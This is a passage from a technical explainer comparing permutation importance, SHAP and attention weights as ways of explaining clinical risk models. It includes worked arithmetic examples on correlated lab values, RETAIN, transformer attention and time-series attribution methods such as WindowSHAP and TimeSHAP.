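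Which measure to use depends on the purpose. The SHAP ranking would mislead a researcher who wants to know which data predict the event, because the ward code predicts nothing. The ward code's permutation importance of zero would mislead a hospital checking the software, because moving a patient with high lactate from ward 0 to ward 1 raises the predicted risk from 35% to 45% without any change in health. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), likewise recommends permutation importance for learning about the data, and measures such as SHAP for finding out which features the model used.

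Permutation importance and SHAP can also disagree when the model is perfect. If the loss is squared error and every predicted risk is exactly right, a feature's permutation importance is the average squared change in the prediction when its values are shuffled. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026) prove this for a model that predicts every outcome without error. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, whereas averaging absolute SHAP values does not.

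As in the earlier example, the average absolute SHAP value ranks a feature that adds 30 percentage points to the risk of one patient in a hundred below one that moves every patient's risk up or down by a point. Permutation importance by Brier score reverses the order, at about 0.0018 for the rare feature and 0.0002 for the common one.

### Choices that change the score

Permutation importance can depend on whether analysts shuffle a feature among the training patients or among new ones. A model gives the ward code such a weight by fitting noise, so suppose that events among the training patients happened to be 10 percentage points more common on ward 1 at every lactate level. With 200 training patients, a gap at least that large arises by chance about one time in twelve. With this 10-point gap, the predictions match the training patients' event rates exactly, and shuffling the ward code among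 them raises the Brier score from 0.1625 to 0.1675, an importance of 0.005. The importance among new patients is 0, but the average absolute SHAP value is 0.05 in both groups.

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to a widely used software package, says that features that matter on training data but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit. Molnar's chapter recommends unseen patients, although *Feature Importance*, the same chapter in an earlier edition, made a case for each option and left the choice to the reader. Fisher and colleagues are more relaxed. They prove that training data can give reliable scores if the sample is large enough and the class of models is simple enough. For a flexible model and a few hundred patients, held-out data seem the safer choice.

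The error measure can matter even more. All four predictions in the table are below 0.5. If the hospital counts a prediction as positive only above 50%, the model predicts no event for everyone and is right 75% of the time. Shuffling lactate doesn't change this, so its importance is 0. By AUC, shuffling lactate lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Medical outcomes are often rare, so predictions below 50% are common, and scikit-learn warns that the choice of measure can be critical for such data. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and a co-author withdrew misclassification in 2003 as too volatile when there are many variables, and recommended the margin instead. The margin is the probability the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other.

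Each shuffle is random, so permutation importance scores vary from one shuffle to the next. In a test set of 1,000 patients, a single shuffle of the uninformative ward code typically gives a score about 0.0018 above or below zero. Averaging many shuffles reduces this only to about 0.0013, because the remaining error depends on which patients are in the test set. Error bars that show only the spread between shuffles therefore make the scores look more certain than they are. Fisher and colleagues avoid random shuffles by pairing every patient's record with every other patient's value for the feature, but this takes 999,000 predictions per feature for 1,000 patients.

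A low score may also reflect a bad model. The scikit-learn documentation recommends checking the model's accuracy first, because a feature of little importance to an inaccurate model could be very important to a good one.

### The same lab value twice

Suppose a hospital's data contain the same lab value in two columns. The value is standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals the value plus some noise. A model that gives each column a weight of 0.5 predicts the outcome as accurately as the noise allows.

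Shuffling one column moves each prediction by half the difference between two randomly chosen patients' values. The square of that difference averages 2, so the mean squared error rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Shuffling both columns together, so that each patient gets both copies from the same other patient, moves the prediction by the whole difference, and the error rises by 2. The two columns' separate scores add up to 1, half the score for shuffling them together.

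SHAP splits the credit evenly between the two columns. For a patient whose lab value is 1.6, each column gets +0.8, which together make up the 1.6 by which the prediction exceeds the average. Duplicating a column therefore halves its SHAP value but cuts its permutation importance to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5. With three identical columns, the SHAP value of each falls to a third and the permutation importance to a ninth.

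This can change a ranking. If an independent lab value has a weight of 0.8 in both the model and the outcome, its permutation importance is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. That is higher than the importance of either copy (0.5) and even their sum (1), but lower than that of the pair shuffled together (2). SHAP also ranks the lab value above either copy, but below their sum, because its weight of 0.8 is less than their combined weight of 1.

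Real data can produce a more extreme version. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest on breast cancer data, where many measurements overlap. The forest classifies about 97% of test cases correctly, yet shuffling any single feature of the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. Judged by these scores alone, no feature seems to matter. A new forest trained on only one feature from each correlated cluster still reaches 97% accuracy.

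The scores for duplicated columns also depend on how the model divides the weight between them. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions for every real patient as 0.5 and 0.5, but the permutation importances become 2 and 0. Weights of 3 and −2 also give the same predictions, but the importances become 18 and 8. Marginal SHAP has the same problem, since with weights of 3 and −2 its values are 3 and −2 times the patient's lab value.

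Fisher and colleagues respond by studying all models that predict nearly as well as a reference model and reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance among them. For either copy of the lab value, the lowest is 0, which shows that a model can predict well without that copy. They applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect its formula, so they studied models that predicted its scores well and found that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS.

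### Impossible patients

Shuffling one of two identical columns creates impossible patients, who have two different values for the same result. The training data contain no such patients. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on the model's predictions for them.

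Using simulated data with ten features whose true weights they chose, researchers tested how correlation affects permutation importance. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2. In a linear model, the ranking stayed correct.

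A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on feature 1, but feature 2 is closely correlated with feature 1. The training data contain almost no patients with one feature high and the other low. For such a patient, a tree has to predict the average outcome of some distant group, and where the tree happened to split determines whether that group resembles the patient on feature 1 or feature 2. Changing feature 2 therefore changes the forest's predictions in that region, so feature 2 gets a positive score even though the outcome doesn't depend on it.

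Borgonovo and colleagues found much larger errors in a linear regression with interaction terms, trained on Boston house prices. Shuffling the column for residential zoning raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model did far worse than always predicting the average price would. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the rise was 0.72. SHAP had the same problem. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP gave the property tax rate a share of 448, and the calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000. The model had probably learned large weights that cancel out in real houses, like the 3 and −2 above.

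For a random forest trained on the same houses, the restriction made little difference. A tree predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so it can't produce a negative price. This protects forests only partly, since they overrated correlated features in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

### Conditional permutation, grouped permutation and refitting

Three changes to the procedure deal with correlated features.

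Conditional permutation replaces a value only with values that are plausible given the patient's other data. A simple version shuffles weight among patients of similar height. In a more general version, Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among patients, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert each feature to a bell-shaped distribution, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones.

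Grouped permutation shuffles correlated columns together, so each patient receives all of the group's values from one other patient. These values remain consistent with each other, though they may still be inconsistent with features outside the group.

Refitting trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. This creates no impossible patients, but it requires a new model for every feature. Fisher and colleagues also point out that the result describes two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

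For the duplicated lab value, the rise in squared error is:

| Method | One copy | Both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 2 |
| Refitting without the feature | 0 | 1 |

Conditional permutation gives one copy 0 because the other copy leaves only one plausible value. Refitting also gives it 0 because the new model moves all the weight to the remaining copy. Both copies together get 2 from permutation and 1 from refitting. Without the lab value, the best prediction is the average, and the error rises by the patient's squared distance from it, which is 1 on average. Shuffling substitutes another patient's value, which adds that patient's squared distance from the average, also 1 on average. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, 2025) shows that this factor of 2 holds generally for squared error, so conditional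 permutation and refitting are two ways to estimate the same quantity.

The factor of 2 also largely explains why the four largest importances in scikit-learn's example add up to more than the model's R² (the share of variance it explains). The example is a linear model of diabetes data with an R² of 0.356. The four importances are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, for a total of 0.524.

Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true conditional permutation scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. Feature 1 scores 0.1667 when it is independent of feature 2, but only 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, ordinary shuffling still gave scores near 0.1667 for linear models and neural networks, and higher scores for random forests. Their restricted shuffling gave scores close to 0.0332 for linear models and neural networks, and more variable scores for random forests.

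The value described as the ground truth, 0.0332, measures only the information that feature 1 carries and the other features don't. The feature's weight is 1 in both cases. A hospital can use the ordinary score to estimate what would happen if one lab feed started sending random values, but it needs the refitted score to decide whether it can stop ordering a test. Molnar warns that strongly correlated features usually have very low conditional importance even when the model uses them.

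Breiman noticed the difference in data on diabetes. Ordinary shuffling ranked variable 2 first, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, because that variable largely repeated variable 2. Adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. MCML's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an article from a Munich research centre, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who gets cholesterol as the top biomarker from one method and blood pressure from the other. It explains the conflict by noting that a biomarker can help to predict the disease on its own or add information to the other biomarkers, and that no single score measures both.

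Refitting also gives a different result for the ward code. Shuffling it leaves the Brier score at 0.1675, but a model trained on plenty of patients without the ward code would reach 0.165. Its importance by refitting is therefore −0.0025, so the model would predict better without the code. Refitting is noisy on small datasets, though, because the two models may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. In Reyero Lobo's test on rental-bike data, the refitting estimates had worse statistical properties than those from conditional permutation.

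### What permutation importance cannot provide

A clinician who sees only a permutation importance ranking can't tell whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Lactate's score of 0.045 would be the same if high lactate lowered the risk from 40% to 10%, both in the model and in reality.

Permutation importance also does not measure interactions separately. In the earlier model where the risk rises by 0.4 only if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, shuffling either feature breaks the combination. If the model's risks are correct, each feature has an importance of 0.04 by Brier score, but shuffling both raises the score by 0.06 rather than 0.08, because each feature's importance includes the whole interaction.

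Permutation importance also cannot explain one patient's prediction. The calculation needs the outcome, which is unknown while the patient is on the ward. Even once the outcome is known, the result for one patient is not very informative. Suppose a patient on ward 1 had high lactate and a predicted risk of 0.45, and did not have the event. The squared error is 0.2025. Half of all shuffles would give this patient a normal lactate, which lowers the prediction to 0.15 and the error to 0.0225. The average error after shuffling is therefore 0.1125, and lactate's importance for this patient is −0.09. For an identical patient who did have the event, it is +0.21. Lactate had the same effect on both predictions, so the scores differ only because the outcomes did.

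## What attention weights record

A network with an attention layer computes attention weights for each patient while making its prediction, so showing them to a clinician takes almost no extra computation. Computing them requires neither known outcomes nor shuffled data. The weights cover only one step of the model's calculation, although they can look like a direct view of the reasons for a prediction.

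### From scores to a weighted average

Suppose a network predicts sepsis from 24 hours of data. It first turns each hour t into a list of numbers called the hidden state hₜ. The attention layer then works in three steps.

1. A formula with learned coefficients gives each hour a score eₜ, based on its hidden state.
2. The softmax function converts the scores into weights: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ).
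3. The layer averages the hidden states using these weights: c = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

The final layer multiplies c by another set of learned coefficients, θ, to get a risk score (the log-odds of sepsis), and converts that score into a probability.

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one. For two hours with scores of 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Scores of 11.39 and 10 give the same weights, because only the difference matters. Each weight is therefore relative to the other hours of the same patient. The weights add up to one even if nothing in the record is informative, so 24 equally uninformative hours get about 0.04 each. Weights also can't be negative, so they don't show whether an hour raises or lowers the risk.

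### What a hidden state contains

The attention layer averages hidden states rather than raw data. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues, 2023) compares intensive-care networks that merge all of an hour's measurements into one list of numbers before combining the hours. In such a network, an attention weight on an hour covers lactate, heart rate and everything else together. Some of the networks first group the measurements, for example by organ system, and use attention to combine the groups within each hour. Those weights rank organ systems but not single measurements.

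Hidden states usually combine information from several hours. In a recurrent network, each hidden state depends on the one before. Suppose the first hidden state is just the first hour's reading, and each later one is half the current reading plus half the previous hidden state. The third hidden state is then 50% hour 3, 25% hour 2 and 25% hour 1. If the attention layer puts all its weight on hour 3, half of what reaches the final layer still comes from hours 1 and 2, which have a weight of zero.

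In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) warn against treating attention weights in medicine as measures of how much each input contributed to a prediction.

### A large weight with a small effect

Even if each hidden state held only its own hour's data, the attention weight alone would not determine how strongly that hour affects the risk score. The score is the sum over hours of αₜ × (θ · hₜ), where αₜ is the attention weight and θ · hₜ is the amount hour t adds to the score per unit of weight.

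Suppose hour 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a push of 0.1, while hour 2 has a weight of 0.2 and a push of 3. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.6. Hour 2 contributes more than seven times as much to the score as hour 1, although its attention weight is only a quarter as large. The total score of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of 66%. Swapping the two weights would raise the score to 2.42 and the probability to 92%.

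Now suppose both hours push by 3. The score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3, and any other weights that add up to one give the same score. The prediction then depends on both hours but not on how the weight is divided between them.

With more hours, different weights can give the same score even if the pushes differ. If three hours push by 0, 1 and 2, the score is 1 when all the weight is on the middle hour, when the outer two share it equally, and when each hour has a third. With 24 hours, 23 of the weights can vary freely, and holding the score constant still leaves 22 degrees of freedom. A network with one output therefore nearly always has many sets of weights that give the same prediction.

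### RETAIN

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes an attention network for health records whose predictions can be traced back to single diagnosis, drug and procedure codes. The network represents each visit as the sum of fixed lists of numbers, one for each code recorded at that visit, with nothing from other visits mixed in. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One uses a softmax to produce a weight α for each visit. The other produces a list β of numbers between −1 and 1 for each visit, which multiply the elements of the visit's representation and can shrink them or reverse their sign.

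The contribution of code k at visit j is

ω = αⱼ × W(βⱼ ⊙ vₖ) × xⱼₖ

where vₖ is the code's fixed list, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, W holds the final layer's coefficients, and xⱼₖ is the input value, which is 1 if the code is present. These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the risk score. In this invented example, each list has only one number and W is 1.

| Visit | Visit weight α | β | Code | v | Contribution |
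|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.6 | 0.9 | Irregular heartbeat | 2.0 | +1.08 |
| Latest | 0.6 | 0.9 | Skin disorder | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Earlier | 0.4 | −0.5 | Irregular heartbeat | 2.0 | −0.40 |

The two codes at the latest visit share a visit weight of 0.6, but one contributes twenty times as much to the score as the other. The earlier visit has a positive weight but lowers the score.

Choi and colleagues trained the network on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, using the 18 months of records before diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression, so the simpler representation did not reduce accuracy. They illustrated the contributions with one patient, who had skin problems for some time and then developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin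 codes contributed little, while the recent heart codes contributed a lot. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%.

The contribution formula holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the whole record. Adding two heart drugs to the same patient's record gave the drugs negative contributions, but it also reduced the contributions of the valve disease and irregular heartbeat codes at the last visit, even though those codes had not changed. The drugs' own contributions therefore understate their effect on the prediction. The predicted risk fell to 21.7%. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk of heart failure, but a prediction model can't support that causal interpretation.

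RETAIN's contributions and SHAP values also have different baselines. An absent code contributes exactly zero in RETAIN, so its contributions are relative to an empty record with the same attention weights, while SHAP values are relative to the average prediction.

### Many heads and many layers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no such formula. Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Diagnose*, built an early one for intensive-care data, with 76 input values per time step. In a transformer, every hour attends to other hours. Learned coefficients turn each hour's representation into three lists: a query, a key and a value. The score between two hours is the product of one hour's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the list's length. After the softmax, the hour's new representation is the weighted average of the other hours'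 values. In matrix form, this is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

A head is one set of attention weights. Song and colleagues' network has several layers, each with eight parallel heads, so later layers average representations that earlier layers have already mixed. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so part of every hour's representation moves forward without passing through the weights.

A simple attention layer over 24 hours has 24 weights. A transformer with eight heads and four layers has up to 8 × 4 × 24 × 24 = 18,432 for the same patient, so anyone drawing a heat map of "the attention" must choose a layer or combine them. In the network of Song and colleagues, the last step before prediction merges the hours using weights that depend only on their position in the sequence, so none of the learned attention weights feeds the final layer directly.

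### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the 2010s, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights to show why a model had reached its prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks that classify text or answer questions. Two of the tasks were to recognise diabetes and to tell chronic from acute anaemia, using hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each.

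"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, as they should if they explain predictions. One such measure is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the hospital tasks, the average τ was between 0.38 and 0.47. When the recurrent network was replaced with one that processes each word separately, the average rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This supports the view that much of the disagreement comes from hidden states that mix information from different words.

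Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not a ground truth for word importance, and that hundreds of irrelevant words add noise to Kendall's τ, the rank correlation they use to compare importance measures. But gradients generally agreed more with the effect of deleting words one at a time than attention agreed with either measure, and noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and deletion.

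They also expected different weights to give different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found that the prediction often barely changed. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than one percentage point. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". The search moved that weight to other words, notably "was", and the prediction stayed the same. In most tasks, they found very different weights for a large share of texts.

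Patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights in their summaries changed the predictions, which Jain and Wallace attribute to a few words that almost guarantee the diagnosis. This fits the arithmetic of the two-hour example. If a summary has one telling word, that word contributes much more to the score than the others, so moving weight away from it lowers the score. If a summary has no sign of diabetes, all its words contribute about equally towards "no", so changing the weights has little effect on the prediction.

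Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the evidence on agreement convincing but reject the argument from alternative weights. A network learns how to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, and never showed that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one, and that many weightings can be expected to give similar results when a network reduces a film review, which averages 179 words, to a single number.

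"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest sets all attention weights equal and retrains the network. Performance on two news tasks hardly changed, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

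They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a good deal from one network to the next, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable. It is awkward for anyone who wants to use the weights, though, since retraining a model could change a patient's explanation without changing the prediction. (One of the experiments on hospital time series retrained a thousand models.)

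The third test measured how well a simpler network, which reads each word without its neighbours, classified text when given the attention weights.

| Source of the simple network's weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

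The fourth test trains a complete second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For diabetes, one adversary matched the original's F1 score of 0.775, and its predictions differed by 1.5 percentage points on average. The distance between the two sets of weights was 0.41, on a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 0.69 (weights on entirely different words). Pushing the distance to 0.65 reduced the F1 score to 0.690. Trained networks therefore have less freedom to vary their attention weights than the text-by-text search suggested, but they still have a lot.

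The two sides disagree partly because their tests rest on different assumptions. The search for alternative weights is based on the assumptions that an explanation must be unique and that it makes sense to change the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. This test can't distinguish a network that ignores the words it weights heavily from one that could use any of several equally good words.

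The simple-network test treats attention weights as informative if another model can use them. The diabetes result shows that training put weight on words that help identify diabetes, which reflects the words as much as the original network. It doesn't show that the weights rank the reasons for one patient's prediction.

The adversary test assumes that networks with different attention weights make their predictions for different reasons. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "was" can carry information about "waste" a few words away, so two networks may highlight different words while using the same evidence. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also argues that without knowing the plausible explanations for a text, nobody can tell whether an adversary has found a false explanation or a second valid one.

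How much attention weights can vary without changing the output also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is roughly what the algebra predicts, because a network with many possible answers computes many scores, and the alternative weights have to preserve all of them. Most clinical prediction models have a single output, so their weights are probably among the least constrained.

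Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on if the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution for anyone seeking the one true explanation of a prediction. A clinician who sees an hour highlighted on a screen will usually take it as the reason for the alert, but neither side's results support reading raw weights that way in a network that mixes its inputs.

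### Gradient-weighted attention

The two-hour example suggests correcting each weight by multiplying it by its push. In a network with many layers, the gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight serves as the push. It measures how fast the prediction changes as that weight increases.

An earlier method for transformers, attention rollout, combines layers without gradients. It averages the heads in each layer, adds each position's link to itself to account for the input carried forward, and multiplies the layers' tables of weights together. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that rollout gives the same result for every output, so a patient's map for "sepsis" would be identical to the map for "no sepsis". The paper's method multiplied gradients by a relevance measure passed backwards through every layer, which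 required custom code for each type of layer.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced that measure with the attention weights themselves. For a transformer that predicts from a summary position, an extra position added to the sequence, the steps are:

1. Run the model, choose an output such as "sepsis", and calculate its gradient with respect to every attention weight.
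2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. This gives one table Ā per layer.
3. Start with a table R in which each position is relevant only to itself. For each layer, from first to last, replace R with R + ĀR.
4. Read off the row of R that belongs to the summary position. It gives one relevance score per input position.

In a one-layer network with the pushes from the earlier example, step 2 gives 0.08 for hour 1 and 0.6 for hour 2, which are exactly their contributions. If hour 2 also drew on hour 1 in an earlier layer, with a value of 0.5 in that layer's table, hour 2 still scores 0.6. Hour 1 gets 0.08 directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through hour 2, a total of 0.38. The method thus gives hour 1 some of the credit that raw weights wrongly give to hour 2.

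This method is closer to an attribution than raw weights are because it depends on the output being explained, includes the strength of each position's effect, and accounts for the mixing between layers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, notes that a position can receive high attention without being important for the final class, which is the basic reason for going beyond raw weights.

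Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by masking pixels and tracking an image classifier's accuracy. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, one layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
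| Gradient-weighted attention | 17.3 | 54.6 |

In the second column, most of the improvement over raw weights comes from combining the layers, which rollout already does. The 2020 paper also tested its method without gradients, and the scores worsened by only about one point (from 17.0 to 18.2 and from 54.2 to 52.9). Results on photographs are a poor guide to performance on hospital records, but a 2026 benchmark has since tested the method on such records.

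The scores don't add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Because step 2 discards negative products, a reading that lowers the risk tends to get little or no credit, whereas its SHAP value would be negative. Running the method for "no sepsis" would recover these readings. Discarding negative products before averaging can also give an hour a positive score when its effects cancel out. For example, if one head's product for an hour is +0.6 and another's is −0.6, the hour scores 0.3.

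Multiplying attention weights by gradients doesn't separate measurements taken in the same hour either. The method can rank lactate against heart rate only if the network gives each measurement or reading its own position.

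## How the definitions change for time series and survival models

A network's design determines whether its attention weights can rank single measurements. With SHAP and permutation importance, the researcher determines this by choosing what counts as one feature. In hourly data, a feature can be a measurement's whole trajectory, a window of several hours, or one measurement at one hour, usually shown as a single cell in a heat map. Survival models output a curve, and a feature's effect on that curve depends on the time and the scale.

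### What counts as a feature

The sepsis model described earlier uses hourly values of 48 measurements over 24 hours, plus four fixed values such as age. This gives 52 features if each measurement's full trajectory counts as one, 196 if each trajectory is split into six-hour windows, and 1,156 if each hourly value counts separately.

If a model only adds up its inputs, a measurement's total marginal SHAP value is the same whether the features are single time points, windows or the whole trajectory. Interactions can make the total depend on this choice. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 40% if the patient is over 70 and lactate is high in all 24 hours, and 10% otherwise. A patient who meets both conditions is compared with a background of one younger patient whose lactate is always normal. The extra 30 percentage points appear only when every feature is known, so SHAP divides them equally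 among the features. Lactate gets 15 points in total if its trajectory is one feature, and 28.8 if each hour is a separate feature.

| What counts as a feature | Number of features | Lactate, total SHAP value | Age, SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Six-hour window | 5 | 24 (4 × 6) | 6 |
| Single cell | 25 | 28.8 (24 × 1.2) | 1.2 |

When lactate is split into 24 cells, age's share of the attribution falls from equal to almost nothing, although the model and the patient stay the same. Adding up the attributions for the lactate cells afterwards doesn't fix this, because the calculation has already treated lactate as 24 features and age as one.

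Cutting a trajectory into cells can have the opposite effect on permutation importance. Suppose staff measure lactate once, in the first hour, software copies the result into the other 23 hours, and the model averages the 24 copies. If everything else is as in the example of the duplicated lab value, shuffling whole trajectories among patients again raises the mean squared error by 2. Shuffling only hour 14 changes each prediction by 1/24 of the difference between two patients' lactate values, which raises the error by 2/576, or about 0.0035. The 24 single-hour scores add up to 0.083, about 4% of the trajectory's score, so a researcher who shuffles one cell at a time could conclude that lactate hardly matters.

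Shuffling one cell also creates odd records, such as one where lactate is 1.1 for 13 hours, 6.8 at hour 14 and 1.1 again afterwards. Shuffling whole trajectories, a form of grouped permutation, avoids this.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP matters more here than in a table with one row per patient, because values in neighbouring hours are so similar. If all 24 hourly values are identical and the model uses only the one at hour 24, the two methods differ as they did for the duplicated lactate column. Marginal SHAP gives hour 24 all the credit, which appears as one dark cell on a heatmap, while conditional SHAP gives each hour a 24th, which appears as an even stripe across the day.

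Anokhina and colleagues built a conditional version of SHAP for such data. It fills in each absent cell with a linear prediction from the previous time step plus random noise. For one survival network trained on liver disease records, marginal SHAP gave all the credit to the last time step, while the conditional version gave more to earlier ones. The team warns that marginal SHAP may overstate the importance of recent data. But the lactate example produces the same pattern when both versions are correct, so the pattern alone does not show that the marginal map is wrong.

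Some researchers turn each trajectory into a few summary numbers before training. *Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction* used permutation importance and KernelSHAP on models that take such summaries as input, for instance the last observed value. It rejected both methods for models that take the sequences directly, arguing that they would ignore dependencies over time. That seems too strict, because the general versions of both methods run on any model, and treating a whole trajectory as one feature keeps its internal dependencies intact. The resulting explanation doesn't show which time points mattered, however.

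A cell's attribution also combines the effect of the value with the effect of its position in the sequence. A lactate of 4 may raise the predicted risk if measured at hour 23 but hardly change it if measured at hour 2. SHAP replaces the hour-23 value with other patients' hour-23 values, so it never tests the same reading at a different hour. In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) note that existing attribution methods assume a fixed order and so combine the two effects, and they propose a method for measuring the importance of position.

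### Windows

*WindowSHAP*, by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, addresses two problems with scoring each cell separately. There are far too many sets of cells to evaluate, and SHAP spreads the credit for a run of similar readings over many small values that are hard to interpret. The method, which has three versions, treats a window of hours as one feature, then divides the window's value equally among its hours to draw a map.

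- Stationary windows all have the same length. On records of 120 hours, merging ten adjacent hours cut the computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP on single cells.
- Sliding windows overlap, so that no boundary is fixed. For each position of the window, SHAP treats every measurement as two features, inside and outside the window. An hour's score is the average over the windows that contain it.
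- Dynamic windows start with the whole stay as one window per measurement. The program halves any window whose SHAP value exceeds a threshold, recalculates, and stops when no value exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and lactate's full 24 hours have a value of +12. After the first split, hours 1–12 have +1 and hours 13–24 have +11. The program splits hours 13–24 into +2 for hours 13–18 and +9 for hours 19–24, and then splits the last six hours into +4 and +5. It stops with four windows, and the two shortest cover the hours that contribute most to the prediction.

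A window whose two halves contribute +8 and −8 has a value of zero, so the dynamic version never splits it and the map would show nothing there. The published pseudocode also compares the signed value with the threshold, so a window that strongly lowers the risk would stay whole too. The sliding version calculates its scores separately, so they need not add up to the patient's prediction minus the average, whereas the scores from the stationary and dynamic versions do.

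*TimeSHAP* (2020), a method for recurrent networks, can treat each time step as one feature that contains all of that step's measurements. Its values then rank hours rather than measurements, as attention weights on hours do. To save time, it works back from the latest hour, splitting the sequence into a recent part and an older part and calculating SHAP values for the two parts. Once the older part's value is small enough, it combines those hours into a single feature. If it combines the first 14 of 24 hours, 11 features remain, and the number of possible feature sets falls from about 17 million to 2,048.

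Nayebi and colleagues object that early time steps are not always the least important. An operation or a very high lactate on admission could matter throughout a stay. The lumping rule partly guards against this, because it doesn't lump older steps whose combined value is large, but it misses early events whose effects cancel out.

Where the windows are placed may matter less than how many there are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series and found that equal-length windows did as well as the others or better, with less computation. When the windows differed greatly in length, weighting each window's SHAP value by its length improved the scores. The study covers time series in general, so its results may not carry over to sparse laboratory data.

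### How large the maps become

A patient monitor that stores a reading every five minutes produces 2,016 time steps in a week. With 231 measurements at each step, that makes 465,696 cells, each a separate feature. KernelSHAP's regression needs at least as many sampled sets as there are features, so with 100 background patients, one attribution map would take at least 46.5 million predictions. Grouping the cells into hourly windows reduces the number of features to 38,808, and treating each measurement's whole trajectory as one feature reduces it to 231.

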